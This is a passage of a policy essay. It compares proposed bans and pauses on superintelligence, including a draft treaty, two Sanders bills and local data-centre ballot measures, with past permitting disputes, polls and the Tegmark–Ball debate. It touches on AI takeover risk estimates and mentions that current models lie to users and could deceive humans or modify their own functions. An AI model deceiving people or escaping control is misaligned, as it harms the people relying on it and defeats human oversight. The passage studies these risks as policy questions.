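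*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how a prohibition like the Statement's could work. They think AI companies are not on track to make superintelligence safe. Under their treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the number of arithmetic operations anyone can use to train an AI model. The treaty limits operations because inspectors can track the specialized chips that perform them, whereas nobody can directly measure how close a model is to superintelligence.

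The coalition would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 would need its approval, and smaller ones would not. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so companies have already gone well past the limit. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms let companies build more capable models with the same computing power. People could still use existing models, but the coalition would restrict research that brings superintelligence closer. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

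An executive council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say over changes, so that the council can respond quickly. Tsebelis's work on veto players supports this reasoning. But if every change needed both countries' agreement, either country could keep the ban in place by refusing to agree.

The halt would last "for as long as is necessary to solve critical alignment challenges", which could take decades. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. This condition for ending the halt resembles the Statement's demand for scientific consensus. Meeting it would not guarantee the public buy-in that the Statement also demands, since researchers could solve alignment while most people still didn't want superintelligence.

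### A national halt on data centres

AI companies train and run their models in data centres, which are buildings full of specialized computers. In March 2026 U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill to stop companies from building more of them. He announced it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, quotes the Statement on Superintelligence in its findings.

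S. 4214 covers any data centre that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", and any above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI computing. Construction and upgrades could not "commence or proceed", so a developer with a half-finished building would have to stop. The power line through Maine survived a ban because its developers had already built so much, but the bill makes no exception for work in progress. Companies could still train models in the data centres they already have.

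The halt would end only when Congress had passed one or more laws that ensure all of the following:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before companies release them;
- workers share in the economic gains from AI and robotics, and government policies prevent job losses;
- new data centres don't raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies;
- new data centres create union jobs with strong labour standards; and
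- communities that a data centre would affect have the power to approve or reject it.

One of these laws must also expressly end the halt. No agency could end it by making a finding, as California's energy commission could under the nuclear law. The House, the Senate and the President are therefore veto players for ending the halt as well as starting it, though two-thirds of each chamber can override the President. There is no deadline.

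The conditions wouldn't bind a later Congress, which could repeal the halt without meeting them all, much as New Jersey's legislature dropped its condition on nuclear waste. They would mainly have political force. A senator who wanted to keep the halt could point to any condition that Congress had not yet met, such as preventing job losses from AI, which could take a very long time.

### Local vetoes after the halt

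Under S. 4214, even if Congress met the national conditions for resuming construction, every new or upgraded AI data centre would still need the agreement of the communities it affected, giving them a veto over each site.

The bill does not define an affected community or specify how one would decide. England's 2015 rule on wind farms left the same question to local councils, some of which reportedly treated a single objection as proof that a proposal lacked support. The question is harder for data centres because they can raise electricity costs, one of the harms the bill lists, for all of a utility's customers, so a town 50 miles away might reasonably claim to be affected.

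Suppose a company needs one site and can apply to ten communities, each with a 20% chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is about 89% (1 − 0.8^10). But if each of the ten sites needs the consent of three communities, each with the same 20% chance of agreeing, the company's chance of getting a site falls to about 8%. The number of communities with a say over each site could matter more than how hostile any one of them is.

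A data centre can be built in any community that accepts it, whereas a power line needs permission along its whole route. Local vetoes would therefore do little to stop AI development if a few places welcomed data centres and had enough land and electricity. They would matter much more if nearly every community refused.

Unlike California's environmental law, under which almost anyone can go to court, the bill gives nobody a new right to sue. The Energy Secretary would enforce the halt through subpoenas, inspections and conditions on future permits. The laws that ended the halt could still create a right to sue.

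S. 4214 would also block exports of AI chips and computers to countries without comparable laws if the buyer wanted them for a data centre or for training large models. The ban would take effect immediately, before the United States had such laws itself. congress.wiki's page on the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, lists no progress since its introduction on 25 March 2026.

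### A permanent ban on superintelligence

In September, Sanders announced a second bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, with Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. It would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, and would pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules.

The bill's definition of superintelligence became narrower in September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill unveiled on 23 September defined superintelligence as AI that "exceeds" human abilities "across most domains", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.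 Both versions also covered any system capable of disempowering humanity, whatever its other abilities.

A model that matched but did not surpass professional lawyers and programmers might fall under the early definition but not the later one. Even the later definition is broader than the Statement's, which covers only systems that outperform everyone at nearly everything. The sponsors' wording also leaves unclear whether a system must exceed the average person or the best expert, a difference that could amount to several years of AI progress.

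The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives as examples the ability to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify its own functions. Scher and colleagues note that current models lie to their users, so a strict reading of the ban might cover systems in use today.

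Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is ten times the limit in the draft treaty and would not cover DeepSeek-R1. The pause would end once the Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers would then have to submit their plans before starting work and get the department's approval before releasing a system to the public.

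This gives the executive branch a good deal of control over how long the pause lasts. A president who opposed AI development could delay staffing the department, while one who favoured it could appoint people to write lenient rules quickly. President Trump has said he wants to encourage superintelligence, so he would be more likely to hurry.

The ban on superintelligence itself would not end upon a scientific consensus or a referendum, or under any other set condition, though Congress could repeal it at any time. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by his office, Sen. Bernie Sanders argues that "the American people and people throughout the world must determine that future". But under his bill, Americans could do so only by electing a Congress that would change the law, and people elsewhere would have no vote.

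The sponsors' summaries describe punishments for violators rather than lawsuits by citizens. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

| Proposal | What it forbids | What ends the prohibition | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus and strong public buy-in | Not specified |
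| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Training above 10^24 operations, and some research | Solving the critical alignment problems | A council led by the United States and China |
| S. 4214 | Building or upgrading AI data centres | New laws that expressly end the halt | Congress and the President, then affected communities for each site |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: ban | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Only repeal | Congress and the President |
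| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: pause | Developing other advanced AI | Safety rules and a review process | A new federal department |

Landes gives the bill's numbers as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 and reports that both versions were still in committee after the November 2026 midterms. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press story, described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats have since won both chambers, but Trump could veto the bill. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce this one and S. 4214 in January 2027.

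### What polls asked

In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute's newsletter cited a poll in which nearly 70% of American voters, and about the same share of Republicans, called oversight of AI companies "extremely" or "very" important. Oversight can mean anything from publishing safety tests to a ban, so the poll can't show how many respondents would support either bill.

The newer polls mostly concern data centres. The results below are as news outlets reported them in 2026.

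| Pollster | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, August | They opposed data centre development in their community | 75% |
| Pew Research Center | They would not be comfortable with a new data centre in their area | about 60% |
| Ohio Northern University, October (Ohio only) | They opposed data centre construction in their community | 55% |
| AP-NORC | They were "extremely" or "very" concerned about AI's environmental impact | 53% |

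The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports the Heatmap figure, and FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports those from Pew and Ohio Northern. Oddly, fewer people told Pew they would be uncomfortable with a data centre than told Heatmap they opposed one. The pollsters may have offered different answer options, such as "not sure". It is therefore safer to conclude that a majority objects to local data centres than to rely on any exact figure.

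Reports of these polls also sometimes fail to distinguish between opposing data centres nearby and opposing them everywhere. In *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, Slade, Stockton and colleagues cite a March Gallup poll as finding that 70% of Americans disapprove of data centres. But Gallup's own report in May was titled "Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area". If both refer to the same survey, the 70% includes people who might accept a data centre in another county.

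In an NBC exit poll, 56% of midterm voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Some of these voters may have voted for candidates who supported the industry. Electricity bills may have mattered more to these voters than AI itself.

None of these questions covered whether anyone should build superintelligence or how large a majority should count as consent. People could oppose a data centre near their home and welcome superintelligence, or the reverse.

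### The November 2026 ballot measures

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 proposals that would have allowed or supported data centres.

Only five of the 40 results were complete bans, and nine had no legal force. Some coverage exaggerated the results. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reported that, apart from one town, voters had banned construction or halted every planned facility.

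| Effect of the vote | Number of measures |
|---|---|
| Banned all data centres | 5 |
| Banned large data centres, or all with narrow exceptions | 12 |
| Paused development for six months | 3 |
| Rejected rezoning, a new permitted use or terms for negotiating with a developer | 6 |
| Added zoning rules, a voter-approval requirement or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Expressed opposition or declined to express support, without legal force | 9 |

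The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a rule that would have required public hearings before the local government approved large industrial projects, including data centres. Rejecting a new veto point is not quite the same as voting for a data centre.

Voters had decided six other measures earlier in the year, favouring limits each time. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) lists four more scheduled for December in Arkansas, Maine and North Dakota. Other trackers give slightly different totals, probably because they count different measures.

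Slade and colleagues, who write for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, report that 77% of the 265,967 votes cast on the local measures favoured restrictions. In the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard, 76% and 77% voted for outright bans. These shares are much higher than the 55% opposition that Ohio Northern found statewide, probably because measures reach the ballot mainly where many people already object to a data centre. The overall 77% therefore doesn't estimate national opinion, though it leaves little doubt about opinion in the places that voted.

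### New consent requirements

A few of the measures created consent requirements similar to those in the national proposals, but they specify who must agree. Bonatesta reports that in Grove City, Ohio, any development that would cover over 50 acres, draw over 20 megawatts of power or use over half a million gallons of water a day now needs voter approval. Voters in Janesville, Wisconsin, gave themselves a vote on any project costing more than $450 million on the site of a former General Motors factory. Ballotpedia News reports that a developer had proposed an $8 billion data centre campus there, with 11 buildings that would draw 800 megawatts.

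Janesville's threshold depends on cost, so it could also require a vote on a large new car factory. Grove City's rule covers other kinds of development too. A town that wrote such a rule to stop data centres might also make other projects harder to build.

One Kansas community's measure imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. The New Republic reports that only another public vote can reverse it before then. The ban therefore has the clearest conditions for ending of any of the measures. Officials there would have to persuade voters to lift it early, whereas English ministers could abolish their wind farm rule in a day.

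A few hundred signatures can be enough to force a vote. Residents of Clarksville, Arkansas, collected 425 for each of two referendums on the financing of data centres, one of which concerns up to $50 billion in bonds. They still needed a majority of voters to reject the bonds. At a housing hearing, by contrast, 20 objectors may influence the decision without anyone finding out what the rest of the town thinks.

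### Who objected and why

Citizens, rather than elected officials, initiated more than half of the measures. Mother Jones quotes Jamil Davis, an organizer with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, who says that people he visited almost always brought up utility bills and data centres. Water use and air pollution are other common complaints. In Memphis, Tennessee, Black-led groups campaigned against pollution from a facility owned by Elon Musk's xAI. In Joliet, Illinois, where Black and Latino residents had long fought pollution from warehouses, nearly 80% voted for restrictions.

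The opposition spanned political parties and types of place. Keith Durkin of Ohio Northern University said that attitudes in Ohio differed little between cities, suburbs and farming areas. Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) had already described opposition in Republican states such as Georgia and Indiana. Peter Hubbard, a Democrat who won a seat on Georgia's utility commission in 2025, said voters worried that data centres would use up water, electricity and land while paying little tax.

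Landes points out that the local measures concerned costs and infrastructure rather than AI research, so they don't show support for a ban on superintelligence. That seems right, because most of the reported complaints would also apply to a data centre that streamed films. The votes do show many people want a say over AI infrastructure near their homes, and some organizers want this on principle, whatever the effects on bills.

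Data Center Resistance, a group that opposes the projects, estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. The estimate comes from one side and may be biased, but if it is even roughly right, money did not decide these votes. The better-funded side also lost in Maine, but rival power companies backed the opponents there, whereas most local campaigns against data centres seem to have had little money.

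### Whether projects stopped

It is too soon to tell how many projects the November votes will stop. Beck (2026), in *Ohio Voters Lead Data Center Pushback In Ballot Questions*, reports that the votes put obstacles in the way of projects from Amazon, Meta and others. But some developers already have permits, and National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* explains that state law often protects such projects from new restrictions. A vote may therefore be more effective against future data centres than against the project that prompted it.

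Earlier figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs. It found that local opposition blocked six projects and delayed ten between May 2024 and March 2025, worth $64 billion in total. Over roughly the next three months, opposition blocked eight and delayed nine, worth $98 billion. The rate of blocked projects thus rose from about one every two months to more than two a month.

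Part of the increase may reflect the construction boom, since more proposals give people more to oppose. The count also comes from public sources such as news reports and lawsuits, so greater press attention could have raised it. The dollar totals combine cancelled and delayed projects. The $98 billion includes a $17 billion project near Atlanta that went on hold when the county imposed a 180-day moratorium, although the developer could still build it later.

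A blocked project may also reappear elsewhere, as the Imperial Valley solar farm did. The Data Center Watch totals therefore measure how much investment local opponents successfully resisted at particular sites, not how much computing the country lost. If developers moved most of these projects to more welcoming towns, the refusals changed who lives near the data centres but did little to slow AI development.

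Moving a data centre project becomes harder when whole states impose limits. Oregon has paused certain permits for new and expanded data centres. Slade and colleagues report that Governor Greg Abbott of Texas paused new grid connections during an energy audit, and that Gina Hinojosa, who defeated him in November, promised an immediate statewide moratorium. In Ohio, a proposed ban on data centres above 25 megawatts failed to qualify for the 2026 ballot but may return.

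More Perfect Union counted at least 47 winning congressional candidates who had campaigned for a federal moratorium, about 9% of Congress. Others may support a moratorium without having campaigned on it, but the count suggests that S. 4214 would still be far from having the votes to pass.

The restrictions may also create organized incumbents, because owners of existing data centres could profit from keeping the local bans that their industry campaigned against. According to the National Law Review article, which advises developers and investors, data centres that already have permits and power appear to be gaining value. If towns make it harder to build competitors, the owners of existing facilities can charge higher rents.

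## Whether a national consent rule would behave like project permitting

Like a refused building permit, a prohibition on superintelligence would block development until someone changed the decision. Past permitting disputes show who has changed such decisions, and how. The table compares the main cases with the Statement on Superintelligence.

| Case | Number of decisions | Who can refuse | Default | What would end a refusal | Was it reversed? |
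|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal environmental review | One per project | Federal agencies; judges can send a study back | Not built | A corrected study and a new approval | Not at Searchlight Wind, where the agency closed the application |
| California's review of housing | One per project | Cities; judges can cancel an approval | Not built | A corrected study and a new approval | Yes, at People's Park, after a new law |
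| English wind farm rule, 2015–24 | One per application | Local councils | Not built | Backing of the local community | Yes, a new government abolished the rule |
| Maine power line | One statewide vote | Voters | Going ahead under permits | None set for the Upper Kennebec region | Yes, through the courts |
| Alpine solar plants at Ilanz/Glion | One local vote | Voters | Not built | None set | No, the developer gave up |
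| State restrictions on nuclear plants | One law or set of laws in each of 14 states | Legislatures, and voters in some states | Forbidden | Often a federal waste site | Six states repealed theirs |
| US data centre votes, November 2026 | 41 local measures | Voters | Allowed until restricted | Varies by town | Too early to tell |
| Statement on Superintelligence | One prohibition | Not specified | Forbidden | Scientific consensus and strong public buy-in | Not in force |

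Each of these reversals came from a new law, a change of government or a court ruling, and none came from meeting the stated condition. If a ban on superintelligence followed the same pattern, the wording of its release condition would matter less than how easily a government could repeal the ban. These are mostly well-known disputes, though, so they can't show what share of ordinary refusals last.

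### One refusal or thousands

Much of the harm that critics of permitting describe is the combined effect of many local refusals. Each town that turns away an apartment block may have a good reason, yet the region ends up short of homes. A single national decision avoids this problem because the same electorate weighs both the benefits and the risks, at least those within the country.

But a single national decision also means that a refused developer cannot try elsewhere in the country. Suppose 100 towns each have a 30% chance of refusing apartments and decide independently. About 70 will allow them, and a developer refused by one town can try the next. If the country makes one decision about superintelligence, a 30% chance of refusal is a 30% chance that nobody may build it anywhere in the country, even if refusing is a mistake.

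A national rule might not remain a single decision either. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) reports that 38 states passed about 100 AI measures in 2025. Congress can override (preempt) state laws, but it doesn't have to. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking an AI safety bill so that it would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one. If Congress took the same approach to a ban on superintelligence, a state could keep its own ban after the federal government lifted the national one.

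Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would go further towards project-by-project permission. In a 2025 podcast debate, Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, he defended the Statement against Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Tegmark said that a law wouldn't need to define superintelligence. Companies would instead have to convince an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, that each powerful system met safety standards. The agency would therefore decide on each system separately, much as a planning board does with each building.

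### Who would be organized

Olson's theory predicts that the neighbours of an apartment block will organize more easily than the renters who would benefit from it. With superintelligence, AI developers are the small group with the most at stake, and the public, like the renters, is harder to organize. *The perpetual technological cage*, by a signatory of the Statement, makes the related argument that without a global consensus everyone will share the risks but not the gains. A consent requirement would then give the public some power against a better-organized industry.

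The AI industry has lost some important fights even without such a rule. Large technology companies want Congress to preempt state AI laws, but Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) notes that the Senate rejected a broad preemption proposal 99–1. A second attempt failed in late 2025 despite President Trump's support. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credits an alliance of child-safety groups, conservatives such as Steve Bannon, AI safety advocates and the left. Workers in the industry are also divided. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the ban proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, according to the Los Angeles Times.

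Ball worries about other organized groups, such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, whose work AI may replace. In *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he imagines a state agency created only to prevent AI catastrophes. Few models pose that risk, so the staff have little to do. Meanwhile, parents begin homeschooling their children with AI, public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' unions pressure legislators. The agency has no authority over schools, but it regulates the models those parents use. To please the legislators, it finds fault with a developer's safety paperwork and perhaps sues. The legislators reward it with more staff and wider powers.

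The story is invented, though it resembles what happened in Redwood City, where a neighbouring business used an environmental law against affordable homes. It also depends on an agency with some discretion. If only Congress could lift a ban, a teachers' union would have to lobby Congress, as it can already. The temporary pause in the Sanders and Casar bill is more exposed to such pressure because the bill would create a new department. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the department's secretary would adjust the computing-power threshold for the rules every year. Ball feared a similar power in California's SB 1047, the bill that prompted his essay.

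One reader replied to Ball's essay that having no agency could be worse, because politicians would call for new rules after the first AI scandal anyway, and rules written in a panic would probably be broader.

Established AI companies might also benefit from restrictions. *Reason* argues that firms with large legal departments can cope with complicated rules that shut out start-ups. Washington Examiner's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* compares such rules to Dodd-Frank, the banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, and claims that the law entrenched the big banks. Both articles are about the cost of following rules, but an outright freeze would work differently. It would protect the company with the best permitted model from rivals building a more powerful one, but it would also stop that company from building superintelligence. A company that expected to build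 superintelligence first would have little reason to support a freeze, while one that was falling behind might welcome it.

### Voters who don't know whether they would gain

A national vote would replace the few people who speak at hearings with the whole electorate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that polling by the Future of Life Institute found 64% agreed with the Statement's position and 5% supported the status quo. Tegmark told Ball that 95% of Americans don't want to race to superintelligence, but he was probably counting everyone outside the 5%, including the roughly 31% who took neither position. The institute campaigns for the Statement, so an independent poll would be better evidence.

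Even a fully representative electorate can reject something that would benefit most of its members. The economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed how in *Resistance to Reform* (1991). Suppose 100 people vote on a reform. Forty know they will gain 5 each. Of the other 60, 20 will gain 5 and 40 will lose 3, but nobody knows in advance which of the 60 will gain.

| Voters | Number | Actual result for each | Expected result for each | Vote |
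|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know that they will gain | 40 | +5 | +5 | Yes |
| Will gain but don't know it | 20 | +5 | −0.33 | No |
| Will lose but don't know it | 40 | −3 | −0.33 | No |

Each of the 60 expects (20 × 5 − 40 × 3) ÷ 60, a loss of about 0.33. They all vote no, and the reform fails by 60 to 40, even though it would have left 60 people better off and produced a total gain of 180. If everyone had known how it would affect them, it would have passed by 60 to 40. The voters are rational and have no special dislike of risk, and no lobby has misled them.

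Uncertainty can also help pass a reform that leaves most voters worse off. In another of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples, 10 of 100 voters know they will gain 0.3. Of the other 90, 20 will gain the same amount and 70 will lose 0.067, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each of the 90 therefore expects to gain about 0.015, and all 100 vote yes.

Once the second reform is in force, the 70 losers find out who they are and can vote to repeal it. If voters reject the first reform, nobody learns who would have won or lost, so they will reject it again. Over time this favours the status quo. Fernandez and Rodrik applied the idea to trade liberalization in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where authoritarian governments opened the economy against the wishes of business, which later became the policy's strongest defender.

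In *Resistance to Reform* (2001), Antonio Ciccone disputed how general this bias is. In the paper's simplest example, nobody knows in advance who will gain, and uncertainty blocks only policies that make the population poorer overall. Similarly, if the 40 certain winners in the voting example were as uncertain as everyone else, each of the 100 voters would expect the average gain of 1.8, and the reform would pass unanimously. It fails only because some winners already know who they are, which leaves the other voters with worse odds.

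Ciccone adds that a reform can create its own supporters. When trade opens up, some workers move into the industries that benefit and then vote to keep the new policy, even if they would have opposed it at first. Businesses that reorganized around superintelligence might similarly defend it.

It is hard to say which example better describes a vote on superintelligence. Shareholders in AI companies may be fairly confident they would gain, but most people have little idea whether it would make them richer or put them out of work. That looks more like Ciccone's example. However, Fernandez and Rodrik assumed that voters know the total effect and are unsure only about their own share. With superintelligence, even experts disagree about whether the total effect would be enormous wealth or human extinction. Voters might say no because they are worried about the total effect, which would not be a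 sign of the bias in the 1991 model.

Compensation would solve the problem in the original example. If each of the 60 winners promised to pay 2 into a fund, the fund could repay all 40 losers in full. Each uncertain voter would then expect to gain 1, and the reform would pass. But some signatories of the Statement object to the payments themselves. Tegmark said in the debate that supporters from Bannon to Sanders feared American workers would come to depend on handouts. A promise of money might not win their consent, just as a payment may not satisfy someone who objects to a wind farm because of the view.

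### Mistakes that can't be undone

Delaying an apartment block costs renters money every year, but the city can usually still build it later. If a company builds a superintelligence that nobody can control, voters may have no chance to reverse the decision. Fernandez and Rodrik's result depends on voters being able to repeal a reform that turns out badly. If they can't, approving a reform by mistake is at least as permanent as rejecting one by mistake.

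Ball told Tegmark that Americans usually gain experience with a technology first, deal with its harms through lawsuits, and write standards later. Tegmark replied by contrasting cars with hydrogen bombs. He argued that people could learn from car accidents and add seat belts and speed limits afterwards, but that they can't do this with a technology if the first serious mistake might leave no chance to correct it. Ball had already accepted that lawsuits work poorly when the damage exceeds what the company owns, but he doubted that an AI company would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government.

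Ball and Tegmark differ most about how likely a catastrophe is. Ball put the chance of AI systems taking over and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if governments keep regulating AI as little as they do now. The two figures measure slightly different things, since losing control need not mean mass death, but that can't explain such a large gap.

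A rough calculation shows how the case for a ban depends on these odds. Suppose superintelligence would bring one unit of benefit a year, a catastrophe would destroy 1,000 units, and a ten-year ban would remove all the risk. The ban would mean losing 10 units of benefit, so it is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe without it is more than 1% (10 ÷ 1,000). Tegmark's estimate is far above 1%, and Ball's is far below it. If the ban lasted 100 years, the risk would have to exceed 10% to justify it.

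These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. Someone who counts all future generations might say that extinction would destroy a million units. A ten-year ban would then be worthwhile at a risk of 0.001%, which is lower than Ball's own estimate. But the calculation leaves out any danger created by the ban. Ball fears a tyranny in which a small group controls AI and most people have little power, and he thinks licensing would make that more likely.

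The benefits people would give up also depend on what a ban covers. Tegmark would still allow tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and driverless cars, which he believes could soon save over a million lives a year. He would rather have superintelligence safely in 20 years than rush to build it in three. Ball expects that by about 2030 a system may have solved the outstanding problems in mathematics and may reason about law better than any human, without being dangerous. A ban that defined superintelligence broadly would cover that system too.

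How long the ban lasts matters as much as what it covers. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that a pause on AI could plausibly become indefinite, and that an indefinite pause would probably do more harm than good. Ball similarly told 80,000 Hours that his big concern is locking society into "some suboptimal dynamic". His example in the debate was the FDA, which tests medicines for their average effect on large groups, even though he says many diseases now call for treatments designed for one person. The companies that run the large trials are among those with an interest in keeping that system.

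### Builders who could go elsewhere

A developer who can't build in Berkeley may build in Nevada, but the people who wanted to live in Berkeley still have no home there. Superintelligence built in another country could affect Americans as much as superintelligence built in California. Under a national ban, the country could therefore lose its lead in AI and still face the danger.

Republican leaders use this argument against any pause. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that a moratorium would cost America its edge over China, according to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). Tegmark replied to Ball that China's rulers have their own reason to forbid an AI they can't control. He said that Elon Musk told senior Chinese officials in 2023 that a superintelligence would run China instead of the Communist Party, and that China issued its first AI rules within a month. The story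 is second-hand, and the timing doesn't prove that Musk's warning caused the rules.

Keeping superintelligence prohibited in many countries is hard for the same reason as winning many approvals, because the probabilities multiply. If ten countries could build superintelligence, and each independently had a 90% chance of forbidding it, the chance that all ten would forbid it would be about 35%. A treaty could improve those odds by making the countries' decisions depend on one another. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, an If Anyone Builds It web page that argues for a ban, says that enforcement would not have to be very invasive today, because the most advanced AI needs so many specialized chips and so much electricity. It concedes that AI development might be possible on a laptop in ten years if chips and algorithms keep improving.

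If China went ahead, Congress would come under strong pressure to repeal an American ban, much as rising demand for electricity gave states a reason to drop their restrictions on nuclear power. A worldwide treaty would reduce that pressure and prevent superintelligence more reliably than a national law, but it would also make a mistaken refusal harder to correct.

Ball and Sriram Krishnan, another critic of the Statement, fear that stopping superintelligence everywhere would require a global organization with almost unlimited power. Mowshowitz replies that they offer only two choices, such an organization or superintelligence as soon as somebody can build it, and he doesn't believe those are the only options.

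### What would count as consent

The Statement leaves even more undecided than England's wind farm rule did. Tegmark told Ball that the wording was deliberately vague, and compared the Statement with the campaign for laws against child pornography, in which people first agreed they wanted a ban and experts then worked out the definitions.

That is a reasonable way to start a campaign, but someone would still have to write the definitions before the ban took effect, and those could be broad or narrow. Mowshowitz reads the Statement as applying only to work with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence. He points out that its loudest critics don't expect superintelligence within a few years. If they are right, a ban that narrow would stop almost nothing in the meantime.

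Ball objects in particular to the idea that AI must stay forbidden until somebody proves it safe. He said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had simply declared that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He argues that researchers must build at least large parts of a system to find out whether it is safe, and the ban could prevent this. The government might let one approved group do the research, but he thinks the resulting monopoly could be dangerous too.

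A ban on superintelligence could block some of the work needed to end the ban. Researchers could still study less powerful systems, but nobody knows whether what they learned would apply to superintelligence. California's ban on new nuclear reactors didn't have this problem, because the federal government could still look for a waste site.

Ball and Tegmark also disagree about what a company would have to prove. Ball said that aircraft regulators check many smaller things, such as the chemistry of jet engine parts, rather than asking the maker to show that a plane will never crash. He doubts that anyone could write a similar list of checks for a system as general as AI. Tegmark pointed to nuclear power, where by his account a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years but is free to choose the design. He expects such a target to encourage innovation. Utilities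 have built few new reactors in recent decades, which weakens his example, although cost is probably a bigger reason for that than licensing.

Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe and thinks the aim should be to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Scientists would still have to agree on what level is acceptable and whether a system met it. If "broad scientific consensus" meant 90% of a panel of 100, any 11 members could keep the ban in place. The dissenters might be right, and with human survival at stake it may be wise to listen to them. But whoever chose the panel would strongly influence the result.

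The number of issues under review matters too. Ball said he wouldn't worry much if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, because he would expect the justices to clear models like the next few versions of ChatGPT nine to zero. But he thinks a board with union representatives might reject the same models because they would cost people their jobs. Tegmark agreed that signatories had many reasons for supporting the Statement, and said he would be happy to start with one requirement, that a company make a good numerical case that its system would not overthrow the US government.

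Requiring public buy-in before anybody has seen superintelligence raises a different difficulty, because it would mean voters have to judge it from predictions, as voters do in Fernandez and Rodrik's model. One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from the printing press to the mobile phone, had ever met both of the Statement's conditions. Most people came to accept those inventions, but largely after using them.

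Lawsuits could delay the end of a ban as well. If an agency had to certify that scientists had reached a consensus, opponents could probably ask a court to review the agency's reasoning, as they do with environmental studies. A judge might then send the finding back for more work even if the scientists hadn't changed their minds. Opponents would have less to challenge if Congress ended the ban itself, because there would be no agency finding for a court to review.

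### Congress as a set of veto points

Congress already has many of the veto points that critics of permitting complain about, and those veto points currently protect AI development. Democrats won a 56–44 Senate majority and at least 259 House seats in November 2026, according to Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so even a united Democratic party would need four Republican votes to pass a ban on superintelligence.

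The president could then veto it. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the administration to keep its light-touch policy and sees the threat of a veto as an opportunity for milder regulation. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. The Democrats would need 11 more votes in the Senate and up to 31 more in the House.

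Committee leaders can also slow a bill that many of their colleagues support. Some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their authority over the subject, according to reporting cited by Lau and colleagues. One version of the Sanders and Casar bill went to a committee on government oversight and the other to a committee on commerce.

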